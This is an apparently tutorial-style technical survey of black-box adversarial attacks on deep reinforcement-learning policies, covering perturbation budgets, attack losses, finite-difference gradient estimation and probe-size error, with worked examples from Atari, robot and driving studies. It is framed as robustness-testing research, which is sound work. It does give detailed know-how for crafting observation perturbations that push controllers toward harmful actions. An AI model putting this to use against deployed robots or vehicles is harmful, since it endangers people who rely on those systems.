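# Black-box attacks on deep reinforcement-learning policies by finite-difference gradient estimation and projected gradient descent

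## The policy, its observations and what an attacker can see

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a stretch of road. It receives a numerical reward after each step and adjusts itself over many attempts to collect more. Training produces a policy, which is a function that takes in an observation and returns an action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes that function. Neural networks have a well-documented weakness to small, carefully chosen changes in their input, which can make the output very different.

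Some attacks exploit this without knowing the network's weights. The attacker gives the policy slightly different versions of an observation, records how the outputs change, and uses the differences to estimate which way to push the observation to make the policy's preferred action look worse. This estimate is a finite-difference gradient. The attacker then moves the observation in that direction in small steps, bringing it back within a fixed limit whenever a step takes it outside. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Testers can run the same procedure in simulation to measure how much a policy's good scores depend on clean inputs.

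### One decision

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained policies on Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball across a screen, and three other Atari games. The input was the last four frames in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, with every pixel scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The policy needs four frames because a single Pong frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading.

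A deep Q-network (DQN) turns those numbers into one score for each available action. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) uses a version of Pong in which the actions are up, down and stand still. If the scores are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.31, the paddle moves up because that action has the highest score.

Each score is an action value, or Q-value: the network's estimate of the reward still to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the quantity that the network estimates is

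$$Q(o,a) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid a_t = a\right]$$

where o is the observation, a the action and r the reward at each step. Behzadan and Munir set γ to 0.99, so a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately. The preferred action is the one with the highest value on the unaltered observation, $a^* = \arg\max_a Q(o,a)$. Only the ranking matters for what the paddle does. In the example an attacker has to close a gap of 0.04 between up and down, and can ignore everything else.

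The return is the total reward the agent actually collects over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Attackers usually want to lower the return. It differs from the Q-value, which is a forecast by the network. Huang and colleagues averaged the return over ten runs, without discounting.

The motor in a robot's joint takes a torque, which can be any real number within some range, so a network cannot output a separate score for each possible torque. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common training method for such tasks, uses two networks. The actor maps an observation to a vector of numbers, such as one torque per joint. The critic takes an observation and an action and returns a Q-value. During training, the actor shifts its outputs towards actions that the critic scores higher. After training, the actor alone can run the robot, so $a^*$ is the actor's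 output and the critic may never leave the developer's machine. Several early attacks needed the critic. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) judged this requirement impractical in many cases.

### How small a small change is

The attacker adds a perturbation η to the observation, and the policy receives o + η. A budget ε limits it. The usual limit applies to the largest change in any single input:

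$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \epsilon$$

This is the largest-change norm, or L∞ norm. Under it, the attacker can change all 28,224 numbers at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 grey steps in an ordinary image file. Huang and colleagues used an ε as small as 0.001, about a quarter of one step. They point out that such an image is identical to the original after conversion to 8-bit encoding. The change is therefore invisible, but any later rounding of the pixels would erase it, so the attacker has to add it after the last rounding, close to the network itself.

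The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes across all inputs, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few of them. Huang and colleagues limited this sum to ε times the number of inputs. For their Atari images at ε = 0.001, the limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. In one of their Pong examples, the optimal L1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

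An ε means little without its units, so attacks can't be ranked by severity from their ε values alone. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) scaled observations to between 0 and 1 and allowed an ε of 0.005 or 0.01 in Atari games and robot simulations, but 0.05 or 0.1 in a driving simulator. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the limit to raw sensor readings, with budgets from 0.003 in one environment to 0.20 in others.

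### The world keeps its true state

The attacker changes only what the policy receives. In Pong, the game still computes the next frame from the ball's real position and the paddle's actual move. Zhang and colleagues formalized this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In a state s, an adversary ν replaces the observation with ν(s), the policy picks its action from ν(s), and the environment transitions from s. They give the example of a car that plans its route from an inaccurate GPS reading, turns in the wrong place and hits a wall.

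An altered observation does harm only if it changes the policy's action. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with attacks on the environment's dynamics, such as altering road friction. A single change to the dynamics affects everything that follows, whatever action the policy takes.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the value an adversary can take away is at most a constant times the largest shift it can cause in the policy's distribution over actions. When γ is 0.99, the constant is roughly 20,000 times the largest single reward. A DQN either keeps its action or switches, so the shift is either zero or the maximum. The bound therefore guarantees zero loss if no allowed perturbation can change any action, and is too loose to be informative otherwise.

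A policy that earns high returns on clean observations can still fail under attack. In a three-state toy environment from the same paper, the policy that is optimal on clean observations earns nothing once an adversary misreports the states. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward, because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

### Where the method came from

These attacks developed from work on image classifiers. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, traces them to two 2014 papers. Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Gradient attacks on policies followed in early 2017. Behzadan and Munir used a replica to attack a DQN while it was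 still learning, and Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to trained policies. Later that year, two groups independently used finite differences to attack image classifiers whose gradients they could not access: Chen, Zhang and colleagues in *ZOO*, and Bhagoji, He and colleagues in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. *Prior Convictions* (2018) credits Chen and colleagues with the first PGD-style attack of this kind. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then applied the method of Bhagoji and colleagues to policies; Warren He, Bo Li and Dawn Song worked on both papers. The 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues is a later version of that work, with tests on a physical robot.

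### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the policy's weights and can compute the exact gradient of any output with respect to the observation. Without the weights, the possible attacks depend on what a query returns, where a query is one evaluation of the policy on an input the attacker chooses. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers partly by this criterion. Their levels also apply to policies, with one addition for continuous actions.

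| Access | What one query returns | Do finite differences work? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anything, including exact gradients | Yes, but the attacker has no need of them |
| Scores | A number for every action | Yes |
| Continuous action | The action vector, e.g. joint torques | Yes |
| Discrete action only | The name of the chosen action | No |
| No queries | Nothing | No |

An attacker can estimate a gradient by finite differences only if the output they observe can change by small amounts. Suppose the attacker brightens one pixel by 0.001 and the value of "up" rises from 0.6200 to 0.6203. The estimated slope for that pixel is 0.3. If the attacker sees only the chosen action, the same test returns "up" both times, so the estimated slope is zero, as it will be for almost every other pixel. Huang and colleagues had the same problem even with access to the weights. The gradient of a DQN's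 final choice is zero for almost all inputs, so they converted the Q-values to probabilities and worked from those instead. A DDPG policy outputs continuous actions, such as a torque that can move from 0.41 to 0.42, so an attacker who sees only the chosen action can still estimate how it responds to the input.

An attacker can sometimes succeed with only some of the policy's scores. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, the conference version of Bhagoji and colleagues' 2017 paper, notes that an attacker who wants any wrong answer, rather than a particular one, needs only the probabilities of the two most likely classes. In the Pong example, those would be the scores for up and down. An attacker who cannot query the policy can still train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the policy, and hope that inputs that fool the surrogate also fool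 the policy.

"Black-box" covers several rows of that table, and authors have never agreed on which. Chen and colleagues noted the confusion in 2017 and used "no-box" for the case without queries. Huang and colleagues had just described a black-box attacker who makes no queries but has the training environment and, in the easier of two variants, the network architecture and training algorithm. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), the black-box attacker can query the policy but cannot compute its gradient. Definitions still differ in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) defines the term by queries that return either the final decision or all the scores, while *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves it for an attacker with no information about the target policy. Fan and colleagues' attacker also makes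 no queries, and works from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and practice in a matching environment. A claim that a policy "withstood black-box attacks" is nearly meaningless unless its authors say which of these attackers they tried.

### Querying a policy and altering its input

Pan and colleagues name two settings in which an outsider could query a policy without seeing inside it: the developer ships an executable copy to customers, or offers the policy as an online service. An online service can charge for each query, limit the rate or detect unusual traffic. A copy on the attacker's hardware has none of those limits, but an attacker who holds the file may also be able to extract the weights, and would then not need finite differences. Finite differences would still be useful in the case Suya and colleagues describe, where the model runs on the attacker's machine inside a secure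 enclave that protects the parameters but doesn't limit queries.

Neither setting specifies what a query returns, either. Against a DQN, the attack by Pan and colleagues uses the Q-values, but a game-playing program or a robot controller would ordinarily output only an action. Unless the interface also exposes the scores, an attacker querying a discrete policy in either setting sees only the chosen action, and the method does not apply.

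The attacker needs to read and change the policy's live observations as well as query the policy. The attacker can use queries to find a perturbation that would work, but it does damage only if it is added to an observation that the working policy is about to receive. The attacker must read that observation first, because finite differences measure slopes around one particular input, and then change it before the policy acts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly notes that someone who wants to degrade a classifier's performance for other users needs access to the data stream. It is hard to run the queries on the live policy itself. A test input sent to a robot's live controller makes the robot move, and the situation has changed by the time the second test input arrives. The attacker therefore wants a separate copy of the policy to experiment on.

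In simulation, a tester can easily query a policy and change its observations, because the simulator can pause for thousands of queries and then pass the policy any observation the tester chooses. On a real system, changing the observations is harder than querying the policy, but most of the literature assumes the attacker can do it. Pan and colleagues write that an attacker can "definitely" query the network and "may" be able to change the observations. They describe their attacker as weaker than one who could compromise the robot's software in general. Yet they also rate attacks on the environment's dynamics as the more realistic risk because those need no access to the policy's software, which suggests that changing an observation pixel by pixel usually does require such access.

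## Choosing what the attack should minimise

An attacker wants to lower the policy's return but can't measure the return from a single query. The attack therefore minimises a loss that the attacker computes from the policy's outputs. The gradient estimates and the steps that follow depend on this loss, so if it doesn't track the policy's actions, the attack can steadily reduce it without changing any of them.

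### The preferred action and its rivals

The simplest loss is the preferred action's Q-value on the altered observation:

$$L_{\text{value}}(\eta) = Q(o+\eta,\, a^*)$$

Here $a^*$ stays fixed while the observation changes. Suppose three actions have clean values of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, so $a^*$ is the first action. One perturbation changes the values to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. It lowers the value of $a^*$ by 0.8, but the policy still chooses $a^*$, and its lead over the second action grows from 0.2 to 0.3. Another perturbation changes the values to 1.9, 2.0 and 0.5. It lowers the value of $a^*$ by only 0.1, but the policy switches to the second action. An attack that minimises the value of $a^*$ would pick the first perturbation, even though only the second changes the policy's choice.

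Action values can easily fall together like this because they all predict returns from the same state. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked a DQN in a simulated electric delivery vehicle. The policy adjusts a setting for the expected trip length, which determines when an engine recharges the battery. On one clean observation, all five action values were very low, but raising the setting by 10 still had the highest value.

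A better loss compares the preferred action with its best rival:

$$M(\eta) = Q(o+\eta,\, a^*) - \max_{a \neq a^*} Q(o+\eta,\, a)$$

This is the margin. For a policy that always takes the highest-valued action, a negative margin means the action has changed. In the example, the clean margin is 0.2. The first perturbation raises it to 0.3, and the second lowers it to −0.1.

*Minimalistic Attacks* uses the same loss with the sign reversed and with action probabilities in place of Q-values. The paper gives a short proof that the action changes whenever this loss is positive. Earlier attacks maximised the distance between the original and altered action probabilities, which doesn't guarantee a changed action because the probabilities can change a lot without changing which one is highest. Zhang and colleagues use the margin for defence, penalising a DQN during training if any allowed perturbation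 brings another action's Q-value too close to the preferred action's. The penalty stops shrinking once the preferred action leads by a small constant c.

One weakness of the margin is that its slope accounts for only the current runner-up, while a third action might be easier to raise above the top action. An attacker with score access can check this without extra queries, because the same queries give the slope of the gap to each rival.

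### Cross-entropy and saturation

Attacks on image classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, and several attacks on policies inherited it. The attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{Q(o,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(o,b)}}$$

Cross-entropy compares these probabilities with a label that puts probability 1 on one action and 0 on all the others. With the label on the preferred action, only one term survives:

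$$J(\eta) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid o+\eta) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(o+\eta,\,b)} - Q(o+\eta,\, a^*)$$

The second form follows because the log of a fraction is the log of the top minus the log of the bottom. The attacker wants J to rise, so the loss to minimise is −J. Wang and colleagues used this loss. They assume that the policy performs well and that any other action will therefore be worse. They also plotted the action values before and after an attack. On one observation, the values clearly favoured lowering the setting by 10 before the attack, but all five were hard to tell apart afterwards. On another, the ranking after the attack looked random. This is roughly what one would expect from a loss that pushes the policy off one action without choosing a replacement.

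The sum in J covers all the actions, so lowering the preferred action's value no longer counts as progress if every other value falls by the same amount. With only two actions, J equals $\log(1 + e^{-M})$ and always ranks perturbations in the same order as the margin. With three or more actions, the rankings can differ. In the earlier example, the useless first perturbation raises J slightly, from 0.714 to 0.729, because the third action gains some probability. That action was never likely to have the highest value, and the preferred action's lead over the second-best action has grown.

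A more serious problem appears when the policy strongly prefers one action. The slope of J with respect to the observation is

$$\nabla J = \sum_{a \neq a^*} \pi(a \mid o+\eta)\,\bigl[\nabla Q(o+\eta,a) - \nabla Q(o+\eta,a^*)\bigr]$$

Each rival action contributes to the slope of J in proportion to its probability. If there are two actions and the preferred one leads by 10, the rival's probability is about 0.000045, so J is about 22,000 times flatter than the margin. If the lead is 20, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the preferred action's probability to exactly 1, so J saturates at zero and stays there when the attacker nudges an input. An attacker with access to the scores then learns no more than one who sees only the chosen action.

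How saturated the softmax is depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the ideal Q-values by ten and doesn't change which action is best, but it makes the softmax probabilities far more extreme. A tester who sees a cross-entropy attack fail should check the gaps between the Q-values before concluding that the policy is robust.

An attacker who receives the Q-values can avoid the flatness of the softmax probabilities by minimising the margin $Q(o,a^*) - Q(o,a)$. One who receives only the probabilities can recover the same margin as $\log \pi(a^* \mid o) - \log \pi(a \mid o)$, unless the interface has rounded the smaller probability to zero. *Minimalistic Attacks* subtracts the probabilities directly, which leaves the flatness in place, but this matters less than it would in a finite-difference attack because the paper's genetic algorithm doesn't need slopes.

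### Pushing towards a bad action

Any wrong action counts as a success under the losses described so far, but some wrong actions are much worse than others. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an Atari game in which the best action is to stay and shoot, and the worst is to stay without shooting, which can get the player killed. An attack that accepts any change of action may cause a harmless one instead.

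Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore aim at the action with the lowest clean value, $a_w = \arg\min_a Q(o,a)$. Their loss is the cross-entropy with the label on that action:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\eta) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid o+\eta)$$

They argue that lowering the best action's probability need not raise the worst action's, which is true whenever there are more than two actions. Their theorem that their loss gives the optimal attack is weaker than it sounds, because they define an attack as anything that makes the worst action more likely, and minimising $-\log \pi(a_w)$ does that by construction.

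Pan and colleagues use the same loss in their finite-difference attack on discrete policies. The softmax formula printed in their paper has a stray "argmax" in front. Read literally, the formula would return an action instead of a probability, and the cross-entropy would make no sense.

The two perturbations from the earlier example score as follows under each loss.

| | Clean | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
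|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9, 2.0, 0.5 |
| Action the policy takes | First | First | Second |
| Preferred action's value (attacker lowers it) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Margin (attacker lowers it) | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Cross-entropy on the preferred action (attacker raises it) | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.855 |
| Cross-entropy towards the worst action (attacker lowers it) | 2.21 | 1.83 | 2.26 |

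The worst-action loss gives a better score to the perturbation that leaves the action unchanged, and counts the one that changes it as a step backwards. Against a policy that always takes its top-ranked action, pushing towards the worst action helps only if that action, or another bad one along the way, becomes top-ranked. This may happen with a large perturbation budget, but with a small one the attack can use the whole budget on an action it could never raise to the top and miss an easy switch to the second-ranked action.

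If the policy instead samples its action from the softmax probabilities, the first perturbation raises the chance of the worst action from 11% to 16% and does more harm on average than the second, measured by the clean values. A tester should therefore find out how the policy picks its action before choosing a loss.

Even the action with the lowest Q-value may not reduce the total reward of an episode the most. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) proves that both suppressing the best action and promoting the worst can miss the strongest attack. In its counterexample for the first approach, one action ends the episode with a reward of 6, and the other leads to a second decision that is worth 8 on clean observations but only 3 under attack. The agent prefers the action that leads to the second decision. An attacker who prevents that action leaves the agent with a reward of 6, whereas attacking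 only the second decision would reduce the reward to 3. The agent's Q-values don't account for this because they estimate future reward without further attacks.

Qiaoben and colleagues make a similar point with a grid in which the best and worst routes share a step. To avoid this problem, they first train a second policy to collect as little reward as possible. Their attack then minimises the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training the second policy requires access to the environment, which an attacker limited to queries doesn't have.

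### Scores on false observations

There is another reason to distrust the preferred action's value. $Q(o+\eta, a^*)$ is a forecast for a situation that doesn't exist, and when it falls, $a^*$ is still worth as much as before in the true one. If the altered observation makes the policy take some other action $a'$, the network's own estimate of the damage is

$$D = Q(o, a^*) - Q(o, a')$$

Both terms use the clean observation, and the altered observation affects only the choice of $a'$. In the three-action example, the damage is zero for the first perturbation and 0.2 for the second, and it would be 1.5 if the attack forced the worst action.

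D would be a natural loss for a single decision, but against a discrete policy it changes only when the action does, so finite differences can't provide a useful gradient. Attacks use margins and cross-entropies instead because these change gradually with the observation. D is still useful for comparing finished perturbations. Pattanaik and colleagues use it this way, trying several points along the gradient direction and keeping the one where the policy's chosen action has the lowest value on the clean observation.

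This check seems to have contributed a good deal to their results. On two small control tasks, they also applied it to random perturbations, without using a gradient. This random attack did more damage than gradient descent on the worst-action loss without the check, and more than the attack of Huang and colleagues. The strongest attack used both the gradient and the check. The comparison therefore can't show that the worst-action loss is better than the one Huang and colleagues used. It does suggest that a tester should evaluate several candidate perturbations by the action each produces, which takes one query per candidate.

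### Losses for continuous actions

When the policy outputs a torque or a steering angle, the action shifts gradually as the observation changes, and so does its value in the true situation. An attacker with a critic can then minimise that value directly:

$$L_{\text{critic}}(\eta) = Q(o,\, \pi(o+\eta))$$

The actor receives the false observation and the critic receives the true one. Pattanaik and colleagues gave both the false observation when computing the gradient, although they used the true one when comparing candidates. Zhang and colleagues call this a glitch and report that correcting it makes the attack more successful.

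Evaluating the critic at the false observation can misstate the harm an attack does, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the policy copy its observation, so that π(o) = o, and let the critic be $Q(o,a) = o - (a-o)^2$. Higher observations are then better situations, and the best action always matches the observation. Suppose the true observation is 1, so the clean action is worth 1. If the attacker reports 0.9 or 1.1, the policy takes that value as its action, which is worth 0.99 in the true situation. Either attack therefore reduces the value by 0.01. With the false observation in the critic, however, the scores are 0.9 and 1.1. The first attack appears to reduce the value by 0.1, ten times the real loss, and the second appears to increase it by 0.1.

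Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, also give the critic the true state, but for a different reason. A critic may be unreliable on observations that were absent from its training, and they found the optimisation more stable without such observations. They study safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy collects reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of speed-limit violations, below a threshold. Their attacks maximise the output of either the cost critic or, more surprisingly, the reward critic.

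Their results show how much depends on what the attacker counts as damage. In one task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit or leaving its lane. Without an attack it averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. An attack that minimised reward brought the reward down to 497 and the cost to zero, because a slower car is a safer one. Maximising reward instead gave a reward of 625 and a cost of 184. A tester who used the standard goal of lowering reward would have concluded that the car stays safe under attack. (The update rule printed in the paper's appendix subtracts the gradient. To maximise a critic, as these attacks intend, one has to add it.)

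An attacker who can query only the actor has no critic. One option is to push the action as far as possible from its original value:

$$L_{\text{dist}}(\eta) = -\|\pi(o+\eta) - \pi(o)\|_2^2$$

Zhang and colleagues introduced a version of this as the maximal action difference attack. It needs only the policy's outputs, so it suits black-box access. At the clean observation, the distance is at its minimum of zero and rises in every direction, so the slope is exactly zero and an attack that starts there never moves. Starting from a randomly shifted observation solves this.

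The distance loss scores large changes of action equally well whether or not they hurt the agent. In the car task above, Liu and colleagues found that the attack with this loss cut the reward to about 501, but the average cost was 0.04, lower than without an attack.

Pan and colleagues instead minimise the squared distance to a chosen bad action, $\|\pi(o+\eta) - a_t\|_2^2$, where $a_t$ is the action with the lowest Q-value. This loss specifies which way to push the action, and its gradient is usually nonzero at the clean observation. Choosing $a_t$ by its Q-value requires a critic, but a tester without one can choose the target from knowledge of the task, for instance full steering lock towards a wall.

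An attacker who lacks the critic can also learn one. Zhang and colleagues record the trained policy's observations, actions and rewards, and fit a new critic to them. Their robust Sarsa attack is named after a standard method for learning Q-values from experience. They add a penalty to stop the critic's estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, since such a critic would give the attack poor directions. An attacker without the policy's weights could do the same, given enough recordings that include rewards.

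Zhang and colleagues compared these losses on simulated walking robots, using exact gradients and the same budget for every attack on a given robot. Their training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns V(o), a forecast of the reward to come from a situation as a whole, rather than a Q-value for each action. One of the attacks minimised V(o+η), the forecast for the false observation.

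| Robot | Return without attack | Lowest V(o+η) | Largest change of action | Lowest Q(o, π(o+η)), newly learned critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

Minimising V(o+η), the critic's value for the false observation, had essentially no effect on two of the three robots. This is the same failure as with the preferred-value loss, but researchers have used this version as a standard attack. The last column differs from the V(o+η) column in both the critic and the observation it receives, so the difference in results can't be attributed entirely to using the true observation. Still, a policy that appears to withstand the V attack, or even the distance attack, may lose four fifths of its return to an attack that uses a better loss.

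### Comparing whole distributions

Many continuous policies output a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and sample the action from it. An attack based on one sampled action then inherits the randomness of that sample. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, compare the two distributions as wholes. Their attack, Distribution-Aware Projected Gradient Descent (DAPGD), maximises the Bhattacharyya distance between them:

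$$B(\eta) = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid o+\eta)\,\pi(a \mid o)}\; da$$

The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 when they are identical, which makes B zero, and approaches 0 as they separate, which makes B grow without limit. Like the distance loss, B has zero gradient at the clean observation, and DAPGD also starts from a randomly shifted observation.

Duan and colleagues gave DAPGD access to the policy's gradients and tested it on three simulated driving tasks. They report that it reduced reward by an average of 22.03% more than the best of seven other attacks. The advantage was 18.67% on ordinary policies and 25.38% on policies trained to resist attack. For the ordinary policies, most of the gain comes from one task, where DAPGD reduced reward by 3.8 points and the best other attack reduced it by 2.6, an advantage of about 45%. The advantage was about 6.5%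 and 5% in the other two tasks.

The mathematics also gives a reason to expect modest gains over the older distance loss. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, B reduces to one eighth of the squared distance between their means, measured in units of the spread. The KL divergence that Zhang and colleagues maximise is one half of the same quantity. The two losses then differ only by a factor of four, so an attack that uses just the sign of each slope would take the same steps with either. DAPGD can make such an attack behave differently only where the observation also affects the spread. Duan and colleagues found that the Bhattacharyya distance beat KL divergence in one of their tasks, so the spread may have mattered there, or the difference may be noise.

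DAPGD's loss requires the mean and spread of the policy's action distribution, but a black-box attacker may get only one sampled action from each query to a robot controller. The attacker would then have to average many samples to detect a small change in the distribution.

### A policy small enough to work by hand

Take a policy with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two actions, A and B, whose values are

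$$Q_A = x_1^3 + x_2, \qquad Q_B = 1.2 - 0.4\,x_1$$

The clean observation is (0.8, 0.5). Action A has value 0.512 + 0.5 = 1.012 and B has value 1.2 − 0.32 = 0.88, so A is the preferred action by a margin of 0.132. The softmax probability of A is 0.533, far from saturation.

Lowering either input reduces A's value. Lowering $x_1$ also raises B's value, while lowering $x_2$ doesn't change it. If the attacker reports (0.75, 0.45), A scores 0.872 and B scores 0.900, so the policy chooses B. Lowering only one of the inputs by 0.05 would have left A ahead. The true inputs are still 0.8 and 0.5, so by the policy's own estimate, choosing B is 0.132 worse than choosing A. An attacker who can't see the two formulas has to use the scores to work out which way to change the inputs.

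## Estimating the gradient by finite differences

Having chosen a loss, the attacker needs its slope with respect to each input. Write x for the observation as altered so far, which at the start is just the clean observation, and L(x) for the loss there. The one-sided estimate raises input i by the probe size h, leaves every other input alone, and divides the change in the loss by h:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

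Here $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. The central estimate moves the input both ways:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

For d inputs, the one-sided formula takes d + 1 queries, because all the slope estimates share the query at x. The central formula takes 2d queries. Pan et al. and Wang et al. both use the central formula.

Take the two-input policy again, at the clean observation (0.8, 0.5), with h = 0.1. The attacker sends four queries:

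| Input | Value of A | Value of B | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | 1.229 | 0.840 | 0.389 |
| (0.7, 0.5) | 0.843 | 0.920 | −0.077 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.112 | 0.880 | 0.232 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.912 | 0.880 | 0.032 |

The central estimate of A's slope in $x_1$ is (1.229 − 0.843)/0.2 = 1.93, compared with a true slope of $3x_1^2$ = 1.92. The one-sided estimate, which uses the clean value of 1.012, is (1.229 − 1.012)/0.1 = 2.17. For the margin, the central estimates are 2.33 in $x_1$ and 1.00 in $x_2$. Both are positive, so the attacker should lower both inputs, as in the worked example, where doing so changed the action.

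The second query already makes the policy choose B. This isn't a successful attack if the budget is 0.05, because the query moved an input by 0.1. Queries may exceed the budget because they go only to the attacker's copy of the policy.

Each query returns every action's value, so the attacker can first estimate the slopes of the raw values and then combine them into the slope of any loss. For example, the slope of the cross-entropy in $x_1$ is B's probability times the difference between the two actions' slopes, or 0.467 × (−0.40 − 1.93) = −1.09. This order avoids the zero slopes that a saturated softmax would otherwise produce.

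### Where the errors come from

Taylor's series explains why the central estimate is so much closer. For a smooth loss and a single input,

$$L(x+h) = L(x) + hL'(x) + \tfrac{h^2}{2}L''(x) + \tfrac{h^3}{6}L'''(x) + \dots$$

$$L(x-h) = L(x) - hL'(x) + \tfrac{h^2}{2}L''(x) - \tfrac{h^3}{6}L'''(x) + \dots$$

Subtracting L(x) from the first line and dividing by h gives the one-sided estimate:

$$\frac{L(x+h)-L(x)}{h} = L'(x) + \tfrac{h}{2}L''(x) + \dots$$

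Its error shrinks in proportion to h. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels L(x) and the curvature term L″, and dividing by 2h leaves

$$\frac{L(x+h)-L(x-h)}{2h} = L'(x) + \tfrac{h^2}{6}L'''(x) + \dots$$

so the central error shrinks in proportion to h². In the example, A's value has L″ = 4.8 and L‴ = 6 at $x_1$ = 0.8. The central error is therefore h² = 0.01. The one-sided error is 0.24 from the curvature plus the same 0.01. Halving h to 0.05 cuts the central error to a quarter, 0.0025, but the one-sided error only to about half, 0.1225.

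The proof in the 2019 version of the paper by Pan and colleagues follows the same steps and bounds the central-difference error by C·h², where C is the largest value of L‴/6 near x. It assumes that the loss has derivatives of every order. This assumption fails for many networks, including the robot controllers attacked in the same paper, which use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from ReLUs consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks.

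On a single flat piece, both formulas are exact. Across a kink, the central formula loses most of its advantage. Suppose the slope is 1 at the current input and changes to 2 at a point 0.02 higher. With h = 0.1, the one-sided estimate is 1.8 and the central estimate is 1.4. If the slope instead changes to 2 at a point 0.02 below the current input, the one-sided estimate is exactly 1 and the central estimate is still 1.4. On average, the two formulas are equally wrong. Both become exact once h is below 0.02. In a large network, many small kinks close together can act like smooth curvature when h is large enough to span them, so the h² rule may still be a fair guide, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

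### Choosing the probe size

Taylor's series suggests making h as small as possible. This fails because the policy's outputs are not exact. The computer rounds them, and the interface may round them again. If each output can be wrong by up to τ, the numerator of the central formula can be wrong by 2τ, and dividing by 2h turns that into τ/h. The total error is then at most

$$E(h) = C h^2 + \frac{\tau}{h}$$

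The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, $2Ch - \tau/h^2$, to zero gives the best probe size:

$$h^* = \left(\frac{\tau}{2C}\right)^{1/3}$$

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, derive a general formula that reduces to this one for central differences. For one-sided differences, they bound the error by $|L''|h/2 + 2\tau/h$, which is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\tau/|L''|}$.

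A value near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic has a rounding error of roughly 10⁻⁷. With C = 1, as in the example, the best probe size for central differences is about 0.004. If the interface rounds scores to two decimals, τ is 0.005 and the best probe size is about 0.14.

| Error in each output | Best central h | Largest central error | Best one-sided h | Largest one-sided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0037 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
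| 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.31 |

With exact or nearly exact scores, almost any reasonable h works. With rounded scores, a probe that is too small can destroy the estimate. These are the estimates of A's slope in $x_1$, which is really 1.92:

| h | One-sided, exact scores | Central, exact scores | Central, scores rounded to two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.44 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| 0.14 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
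| 0.1 | 2.17 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
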